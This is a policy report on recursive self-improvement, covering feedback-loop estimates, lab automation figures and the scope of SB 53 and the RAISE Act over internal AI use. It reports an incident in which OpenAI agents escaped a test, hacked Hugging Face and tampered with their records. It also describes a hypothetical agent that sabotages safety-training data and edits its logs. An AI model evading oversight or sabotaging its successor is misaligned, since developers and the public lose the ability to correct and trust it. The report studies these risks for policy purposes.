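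Recursive self-improvement adds a loop in which each improved system works on its successor, and does so better than the previous system did. Writers use the term inconsistently. Anthropic uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids the term and examines when acceleration becomes "self-sustaining", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

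Fully automating AI research would not necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down even in a laboratory with no human researchers. Progress can also speed up while people still do part of the work, because each person directs more of it.

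### The feedback loop in numbers

Most of the debate is about software, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while new chips take years to design and manufacture. The standard model therefore holds hardware fixed. In this model, A is how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do, and r is the number of times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, research per month grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

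Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous doubling, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. So:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

With r = 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research and therefore 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these times:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
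|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1. The table assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. In practice, they would sometimes duplicate each other's work, which would make both the speed-up and the slowdown more gradual.

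Twelve months is a reasonable starting point for how long the first doubling of efficiency would take. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months, although AI companies were also hiring researchers and buying chips throughout.

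With r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 41 months. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good in month 41, which is impossible because a fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations a second and every task needs some minimum number of them. The model probably fails well before then. Its fifth doubling takes three months, about as long as some large training runs take now, so developers could keep to the schedule only by training faster or by improving existing models without retraining them from scratch. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore tries to estimate how far software is from its effective limits. Even a process that stops early could be dramatic, since ten doublings would improve software about a thousandfold and take just under 40 months in the example.

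### Is r above 1?

The published estimates suggest the answer is yes, but they are very uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years if r stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

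The starting speed also matters a lot. With the 12-month first doubling used above, a tenfold increase in pace would take a little over three years at r = 1.9 and about eight years at r = 1.2. Eight years would leave much more time to pass laws and test safeguards.

The data behind these estimates are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives ranges for r in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that run from below 1 to above 1, and calls the measures of research input and output very imperfect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance that a software feedback loop would accelerate progress at roughly 50%. Even with better records, the estimates could be too high, because the historical data come from years when companies were buying more chips as well as doing more research. If the extra chips were responsible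 for some of the progress, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

#### Can AI researchers manage without more chips?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a million automated researchers sharing one cluster may spend most of their time waiting for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far research labour can substitute for computing power, and gets opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a company could make up for scarce chips with more research labour. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, they are strong complements, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

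The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, automated researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. If ideas can be judged only in very large training runs, the supply of hardware limits progress. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to release more data. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think there are ways around the bottleneck. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so automated research could ease its own hardware limit. That helps only if the savings outpace the growth in the size of the experiments.

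#### What if some tasks still need people?

A few tasks that AI can't do could also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did four-fifths of a research project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only five times as fast. A version of this problem has already occurred at Anthropic, where human reviewers became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formal condition for runaway growth that depends on two effects. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the slower of these effects determines how fast research capacity grows. A company could therefore multiply its AI workforce many times without causing runaway growth if the last human tasks, perhaps choosing which problems are worth solving,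 proved hard to automate.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, but they find evidence that it has been rising. They call the calculation tentative, and it relies on reports of how much faster engineers work, which can easily be exaggerated.

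### How much research AI did by late 2026

AI companies produce most of the evidence on their own automation, and much of it measures activity instead of progress. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed that work under only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the figure was 1% in March. The increase is large, but Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress.

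OpenAI described a similar change in *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September. The company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. But high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

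OpenAI's second report under that title, from November, measured how often agents finished tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise is not a reliable measure of how much the agents improved. The table understates the improvement if researchers began giving agents harder tasks, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks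 that agents fail.

AI also seems to be catching up with people in judgement, though the evidence is thinner. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. When Anthropic instead chose moments at which the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

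#### From busier researchers to faster progress

AI seems to increase individual researchers' output at Anthropic much more than it speeds up the company's research overall. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

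Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagree about how much individual speed-up would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood rejects this estimate and guesses that the pace would double once staff worked about five times as fast. If Redwood is right, the companies are much closer to a large acceleration than Anthropic's estimate implies.

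In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a more direct measure of progress, the pretraining loss of the company's models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, before the developer trains it to follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. One year at the new rate lowers loss about as much as seven years did before.

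A feedback loop would look like this from outside, but there are other possible causes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow again once OpenAI has used up this backlog. A strengthening feedback loop should instead keep the fall going or make it steeper, so results from a few more models should help to settle the question.

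#### When might full automation arrive?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can, by mid-2028, complete research projects that would take people months. These forecasts assume that recent trends continue. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete has been doubling every four months, compared with every seven months previously. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

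The trends could also stall. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, but it describes a scenario in which more data and computing power never give AI the judgement that separates great researchers from competent ones, so further progress requires a new idea. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow progress too.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Waiting for certainty may therefore not be an option. The report also notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on the information companies choose to release.

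### How faster research could lead to harm

Some of the people building these systems also warn about the risk. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns by companies and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues that supplies much of the argument below.

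#### People can no longer check the work

As AI output grows, people can check a smaller share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who read every line in 2024, and still read the same number of lines, would now read an eighth of the code. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, which the company calculates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website before release. The tool is useful, but using it means relying on one AI system to find another's mistakes.

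People could also lose the skill to intervene. A researcher who has not designed an experiment for two years may not recognise a subtly bad one. Chan and colleagues add that recent models have become harder to oversee, citing an incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. An agent working on its developer's own research systems has more opportunities to do such things than a chatbot answering customers.

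#### Flaws pass from one model to the next

A model that helps build its successor can pass its own faults on to it. This might happen by accident, such as when the model writes flawed training data or grades bad answers too generously. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might do it deliberately. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less well understood as models build their successors.

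If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its tasks and the rate doubles with each generation, it would exceed 50% after nine generations. But if developers' checks removed half of the misbehavior each time, the rate would stay at 0.1%, and if they removed three-quarters, it would halve with each generation. The outcome depends on whether the checks remove faults faster than the process adds them, which is harder to establish when AI systems also design the checks and people have only weeks between generations. A secret loyalty could spread in the same way, since the person who planted it in one model would not need to tamper with the next.

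Capable AI could also make its successors safer. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can do safety research, and Claude's April project was on a safety problem. Whether automated research makes AI safer may depend on how a company divides its computing power between making models stronger and understanding the ones it has.

#### Dangerous abilities arrive before the safeguards

Faster research would leave less time to prepare for any particular danger. Suppose that, at today's pace, it will take three years for models to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and two years to develop and install good safeguards. The safeguards would then be ready a year early. If research went ten times as fast, models would have the ability in less than four months, well before the safeguards were ready.

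AI could also speed up some safeguards. Chan and colleagues think that protection might keep pace in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both mostly digital. This is less likely in biology, because even if AI designed a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

This route requires AI to improve at more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as making training code run faster, from "broad" abilities that matter in the wider economy. A loop that improved only narrow abilities might have little effect outside the laboratory, even if the gains inside it were remarkable. Abilities that depend on slow physical experiments, including many in biology, could lag well behind those that a computer can test in seconds.

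#### One group gets a decisive lead

When progress is steady, the difference in quality between a leading developer and one six months behind stays the same. A feedback loop makes that difference grow. Suppose two companies start the r = 2 process from the same level, six months apart. A year after the leader starts, its software is about 1.5 times as good as its rival's. After three years, it is nearly five times as good, although the rival is still only six months behind. With r = 1, the leader's software would remain about 1.4 times as good.

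The calculation assumes that the rival can't copy, steal or buy the leader's advances, but in practice ideas leak. If the leader kept its best systems to itself, its executives would have the exclusive access that makes a coup easier. A government could likewise turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who saw this coming might threaten or take pre-emptive action. The prospect of an intelligence explosion could therefore be dangerous even if r is below 1.

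### A cause of other risks

None of these routes makes automated research one of the harms that the two laws list. Handing all of a company's research to AI would not in itself kill anyone or destroy property, and designing a better model is not one of the listed behaviours. If the new model later helped someone make a nerve agent, or escaped its developer's control and caused mass casualties, the laws would classify the risk by what the model did. The automation would be an earlier cause, which the developer might or might not have to examine when assessing internal use of its models.

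Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to respond to the new problems that recursive self-improvement could pose. Some of those problems would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even if they occurred, such as one company dominating the economy or AI replacing human workers in three years instead of thirty.

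## Does the duty to assess internal use reach automated AI research?

The duty only partly covers automated AI research. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must consider whether the AI agents that do its research could escape its control, or help build a dangerous model, and so cause mass casualties or enormous property damage. It does not have to consider how much the agents speed up progress, how far ahead of its rivals they put the company, or whether its staff still understand the work. Neither law mentions research by AI systems, so the answer depends on a few general phrases about internal use and the definition of catastrophic risk.

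### The rules on internal use

Both laws contain four provisions on internal use, with nearly identical wording in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

- The frontier AI framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- The framework must also describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
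- The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
- The state's form for reporting a critical safety incident must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

The incident form's question about internal use applies to every frontier developer, not only the large ones, but it matters only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident.

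A release triggers much more disclosure than internal use does. A company that uses a finished model for its own research for a year need not publish a transparency report about it, because the company has not deployed the model. Lending the model to an outside contractor doesn't count as deployment either, if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Neither law defines "internal use", so it is unclear whether the term would cover the contractor's work.

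The models a company uses internally can be more dangerous than the versions it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use "helpful-only" models in-house, which comply with any request, and that research systems may be able to change experimental code and start training runs. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that companies have often not put safeguards in place for internal models.

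The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use on their websites, with redactions where necessary, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). By September the legislature had replaced this with confidential summaries, according to the Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries.

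### Why the duty covers some research agents

The argument that the duty reaches automated research has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer that has its own model design experiments, write training code or grade another model is using that model internally.
2. A model with such tasks could hide what it does, disable monitoring or tamper with the model it is helping to build.
3. A model that defeats its developer's oversight in this way is evading its developer's control, which is a listed behaviour.
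4. This could foreseeably lead, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
5. The developer's framework must therefore cover the risk, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of it.

A developer might argue that research on a new model is development and not internal use, since the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately. But a company that has one model build another is using the first model to develop the second. The objection is stronger for a model that misbehaves during its own training, before anyone has used it. The framework's general sections on thresholds and safeguards would still apply to that model, but the summaries of internal-use risk might not mention it.

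In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and hacked another company, so the claim that agents could defeat oversight needs little defence. The legislature also anticipated the problem. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, read the framework provision as requiring companies to address the risk that their models will circumvent internal oversight.

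It is less certain that every such act amounts to evading control. An agent that falsifies the record of an experiment has defeated one form of oversight, but it may still stop when told to. Oversight is a means of control, however, because a developer has to know about a problem to correct it. A regulator would have a good argument that concealment counts as evading control, at least where the agent conceals something that its developer would have stopped.

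Developers are most likely to challenge the premise about mass harm, because a research agent works on code and data, not on power stations or pathogens. An agent could break out and attack systems elsewhere, which would easily fit the definition if the damage were large enough. The harm could also come later, from a model that the agent helped to build. The definition arguably includes this, because it covers a developer's use of "a frontier model" that contributes to harm from an incident involving "a frontier model" that does something on the list, without requiring them to be the same model. A company's use of a research agent in 2026 could therefore contribute materially to harm that the agent's successor causes in 2027. If a court required a single model, the duty would cover few of the ways automated research could lead to disaster.

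The developer must also judge whether the risk is "foreseeable and material". A company that thinks its agents are very unlikely to sabotage anything could say so briefly. Its framework would still have to explain how it reached such judgements, because both laws expressly include circumvention of oversight among the risks to assess.

### Where the duty stops

All of the duties to assess internal use refer to catastrophic risk. They require a developer to look inside the company for the same dangers it must look for elsewhere. A tenfold increase in the speed of research is not an injury or a loss of property, and neither is a long lead over rivals or a research department in which people no longer make the decisions.

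The "risks" from circumventing oversight in the framework provision are probably limited to catastrophic ones, because "including" normally introduces examples of what came just before it, which here is catastrophic risk. A broader reading is possible because the provision does not repeat the word "catastrophic". On that reading, a developer would have to address even an agent that evades monitoring to delete a colleague's data. But the duty still would not cover agents that do exactly what the company wants, since they do not circumvent oversight.

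The drafting history also favours a narrow reading, since neither current law kept the earlier bills' requirement to consider whether a model could help create other dangerous models. The omission isn't conclusive, because general wording can still cover a danger that earlier drafts named specifically, but it makes it hard to argue that legislators meant to regulate automated research as such.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion in an August 2026 report. It notes that frameworks under both laws apply to internally deployed models, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research and development. Proposals for such disclosures are much more direct. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 federal bill that IFP quotes, would require reports about internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without prompting.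 The advocacy group ARI has proposed quarterly disclosures to the federal government about the automation of AI research.

Even where the state laws reach automated research, they don't restrict it directly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* argues that no specific legal constraints govern what companies do with the systems that self-improvement produces. But a large developer must follow its own framework, so a company that had promised in its framework to pause when its agents reached a certain ability would break the law if it continued. Neither law requires a company to make that promise.

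### Four cases

| Case | Must the developer assess the risk? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent secretly weakens its successor's safety training | Yes, if mass harm is foreseeable | "Evading the control of its frontier developer" |
| Obedient agents make research ten times as fast | No | No listed behaviour and no harm that counts |
| Agents build a successor that can help make a biological weapon | Yes, if the successor is a frontier model and mass harm is foreseeable | "Expert-level assistance" with the "creation or release" of a weapon |
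| Agents give one company a dominant lead | No | No listed behaviour and no harm that counts |

#### An agent weakens its successor's safety training

Suppose a company has an agent prepare 100,000 examples that will teach the next model to refuse dangerous requests. The agent deliberately spoils 2,000 of them and edits its logs to hide this. The agent has circumvented oversight and probably evaded its developer's control. If the next model then escapes and causes mass casualties, or helps someone make a nerve agent that injures 60 people, its own behaviour is on the list too.

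The case is harder if the weakened successor causes deaths in some other way, for example by giving hospitals dangerous medical advice. Giving such advice is not a listed behaviour, so the definition would apply only if the agent's earlier sabotage was part of the same incident. The developer could argue that sabotage in March and deaths in November are not a "single incident". A regulator could respond that one act of sabotage caused all the deaths, but the hospitals may also have received the advice on many separate occasions.

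If the agent spoiled the examples by accident, it did not evade control, so only the successor's behaviour could meet the definition. The laws therefore give developers a clearer reason to look for deliberate sabotage than for ordinary mistakes, although either could make a model equally unsafe.

A developer that discovered the sabotage might also have to report it as a critical safety incident before anyone was hurt, because the agent used deception to subvert the developer's controls. But the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer could decide that spoiling 2% of the examples made no material difference, and report nothing. The July 2025 draft had no such condition, so the deception would have been enough to require a report.

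#### Obedient agents make research ten times as fast

In this case the agents follow every instruction, and the company makes ten months of progress in one month. Its staff may approve most of the work without reading it. The case still does not meet the definition, because a lack of human oversight counts only for cyberattacks and the four listed crimes.

Faster research can still matter when a developer reviews its safeguards against other dangers, because it leaves less time to build them. But neither law requires the framework to account for the pace of research, so a company could plan its safeguards as if progress were steady.

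#### Agents build a successor that can help make a biological weapon

The weapons clause covers this successor even if the company never releases it. Which duties apply depends on what the company does with the model. If staff or research agents use it, the company's assessments should consider whether an insider could misuse it, particularly if that version never refuses requests. If the company stores the model and nobody uses it, the main danger is theft. The framework must then cover the security of the weights, but a summary limited to risks from *internal use* could leave the model out.

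Automated research could also take the successor outside the laws. Suppose a model with this ability would need 4 × 10^26 operations to train with today's methods. If research agents made training eight times as efficient, the company could train it with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold for a frontier model. An attack carried out with its help would then not involve a frontier model, regardless of how many people died. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn more generally that better algorithms could put risky models below the threshold. The successor would still be a frontier model if the company made it by further training an existing one, because the count includes the earlier training.

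#### Agents give one company a dominant lead

Suppose the company keeps its best model to itself, wins most of its rivals' customers and drives several rivals out of business. Shareholders in those rivals lose $200 billion, but both laws exclude losses in the value of equity. Customers who might have stayed with a rival are not obviously that rival's property either.

IFP lists this kind of dominance among the serious risks of automated research. The definition would apply if the company's models could carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that destroyed more than $1 billion of data. The company would then have to assess the risk of the attack, but not the lead that made it possible.

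### Three gaps in the oversight of internal models

Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws with the European Union's rules and a 2025 federal bill. Of the four frameworks, the state laws address internal use most explicitly and require the most frequent reports, which are quarterly summaries. The federal bill, by contrast, had no means of enforcement against a system that never left the company. Kwon and Casper still found three gaps, all of which affect automated research.

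#### Unclear scope

Neither state law defines what counts as using a model "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the test could depend on how long or how much a company uses the model, how closely it connects the model to other systems, or how far it relies on the results.

The gap is narrower than it first appears because "extensively" occurs only in the provision on review before use. The duties to assess internal use and to send summaries apply to internal use of any extent. A company whose model leads a quarter of its research could also hardly deny that the use is extensive.

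The uncertainty matters most in the weeks after a company finishes a model. Suppose its researchers start with ten agents and double the number every week. After ten weeks they have 10,240, but nobody may have decided to use the model extensively, so there is no obvious moment for the review. A sensible framework would set a trigger in advance, such as reaching a certain number of agents or giving them permission to start training runs. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to clarify what counts as extensive use.

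#### Fixed dates for systems that keep changing

A company can change an internal model every day, because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February the company trains it further each day, gives it new tools and adds it to new workflows. By March the system's abilities may be substantially different, but if the company regards each change as minor, it does not have to disclose more before the next summary is due.

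Faster research would make this worse. At ten times today's pace, the three months between summaries would contain two and a half years of progress. An accurate summary could be seriously out of date by the time an official read it.

The EU's Code of Practice relies less on a fixed schedule. Companies that sign it must update their assessments when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained tools or uses more computing power when it runs. This suits a changing system better, but the company still decides which changes are material. It could treat each of 50 small changes as immaterial, even if together they turned a coding assistant into an autonomous researcher.

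#### Regulators who don't know what exists

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. These sources of information don't exist for an internal model. Even New York's register of large developers will not show the regulator which models they run in-house or what those models can do.

Regulators in some other industries depend less on what companies choose to report. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial protocols before they begin testing. They also describe several ways to improve AI oversight. A law could apply once a system does work that the company relies on or has access to sensitive infrastructure, though regulators would struggle to check this. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify,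 but computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. Auditable logs of every change would deal with continuous development directly, but they would cost more and require officials or auditors who could understand them.

### What the state and the public learn

The state receives only a summary of "any assessment", so a company need not send its test results, methods or the logs of what its agents did. It could report that it had tested its research agents for sabotage and found the risk low, without saying how many tests it ran or how many the agents failed.

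Read literally, "any assessment" leaves a company that assessed nothing in a given quarter with nothing to summarise. The duty to carry out assessments comes from the company's framework, which must describe how the company approaches them and which the company must follow. If the framework promises an assessment every quarter, the company must do one every quarter. A vague promise to assess risks "as appropriate" might not create a quarterly duty, although New York could object that it does not describe the process "in detail".

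The two states treat the summaries differently once a company has sent them:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule other than every three months | The developer specifies one, which must be reasonable | The developer requests one, and the office must agree |
| Who may see the summaries | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" |
| Express power to share them with other government bodies | None | Yes, at the office's discretion |
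| Express duty to review them | None | None |
| State's yearly report | Anonymised information about incidents | The same, plus anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |

New York's right to refuse a schedule could be important. In California, a developer could propose to report once a year, and the state would have to argue that this was unreasonable. In New York, the developer would have to keep reporting every three months until the office agreed to a different schedule.

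More surprisingly, neither law requires officials to review the internal-use summaries, though both require them to review developers' reports of critical safety incidents. Officials will presumably read the summaries anyway, but California's legislature could still receive a yearly report that lists no incidents and omits a danger that several companies had described in their summaries. New York's office could mention such a danger in its yearly report and recommend changes to the law.

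The public sees neither the assessments nor the summaries. Both states intend to exempt the summaries from public-records requests, but New York's exemption refers to assessments under the section on frameworks, while the duty to send summaries is in the next section. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are not exempt, but would probably lose because the law also requires a confidential channel and limits on access.

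People outside the company can read the framework, which describes the company's general approach. They may learn more if the company later releases the model, though by then the model might have spent months helping to build its successor. The transparency report for that release must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, which, read literally, could include assessments of internal use. However, the Assembly's floor analysis describes the September 2025 amendments as removing those assessments from public disclosure, so a company would have good grounds for leaving them out.

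Companies have sound reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent evaded its monitoring could help others defeat the same safeguards, and a description of research methods could help a competitor. These reasons apply less strongly to basic facts, such as whether a company assessed its research agents at all. They also don't justify giving only summaries to a regulator with a secure channel. Kwon and Casper point to the banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical industries as evidence that officials can examine sensitive information without publishing it.

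In their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but conclude that California must still strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think the state has yet to respond to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI *fully* automating AI research and development. The gaps in the rules on internal use matter well before that point, because a company can lose track of what its agents are doing while people still lead most of the research.

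Their report describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and government bodies verify the companies' claims. For internal use, the law depends much more on trust than on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists will rarely see an internal model, so employees are the most likely source of information about violations.

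SB 53 protects only a few people as covered employees, including those who assess a developer's risks. Such an employee could report to the Attorney General that a summary had deliberately left out an agent's sabotage, because the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if the employee noticed only that research had become ten times as fast and that nobody was checking it, there might be no violation to report unless the company's framework had promised such checks.

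## How have the rules worked in practice since January 2026?

SB 53 has led AI companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but it apparently did not require OpenAI to report the best-known loss of control of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. California's government concluded that the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold. All experience so far comes from California because the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

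### What the companies chose to cover

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. In its December 2025 announcement, Anthropic lists the risks this framework covers as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. These closely match the behaviours listed in the law. Anthropic's separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

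OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also began as voluntary policies. The table shows whether the versions current when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 had a category or threshold for each of the four risks.

| | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
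|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Written for SB 53 and other rules | Voluntary | Written as a voluntary policy | Written as a voluntary policy |
| Manipulation | Not in the announced list | No | No, dropped in April 2025 | Yes, added in September 2025 |
| Automated AI research | Not in the announced list, though sabotage is related | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Not in the announced list | No | No | No |
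| Gradual disempowerment | Not in the announced list | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation within five months. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk since 2023, but decided to address it in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

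Automated AI research is the only one of the four risks for which all three companies had set thresholds, all of them in policies that began as voluntary. Companies have a practical reason to prefer this risk, since they can measure how much work their agents do and how fast their models improve, while there is no comparable test for whether a company has become too powerful. Anthropic addresses concentration of power in its constitution for Claude, which instructs the model not to help anyone seize illegitimate control over society. That instruction applies to the model's behaviour and does not commit the company to test for secret loyalties or restrain its own executives.

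All three companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI still has a reason to examine that risk even though it removed it from its own framework. Anthropic's compliance framework may also cover more than the announcement lists, because the company also uses it to meet regulations other than SB 53.

Companies can change their voluntary documents quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to hold back a model until adequate safeguards were ready, whatever its competitors did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its own safety rules by August because of the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its frontier AI framework, but not to a safety policy outside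 it. Anthropic argued in its announcement that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, but this is true only of commitments in the required framework.

### Can California enforce a promise about an unlisted risk?

A large frontier developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. AGORA's copy of the statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a company also used its framework document to promise not to release a model that is too good at manipulating voters, and then released one, it could argue that the promise was not legally part of its framework because manipulating voters is not a catastrophic risk.

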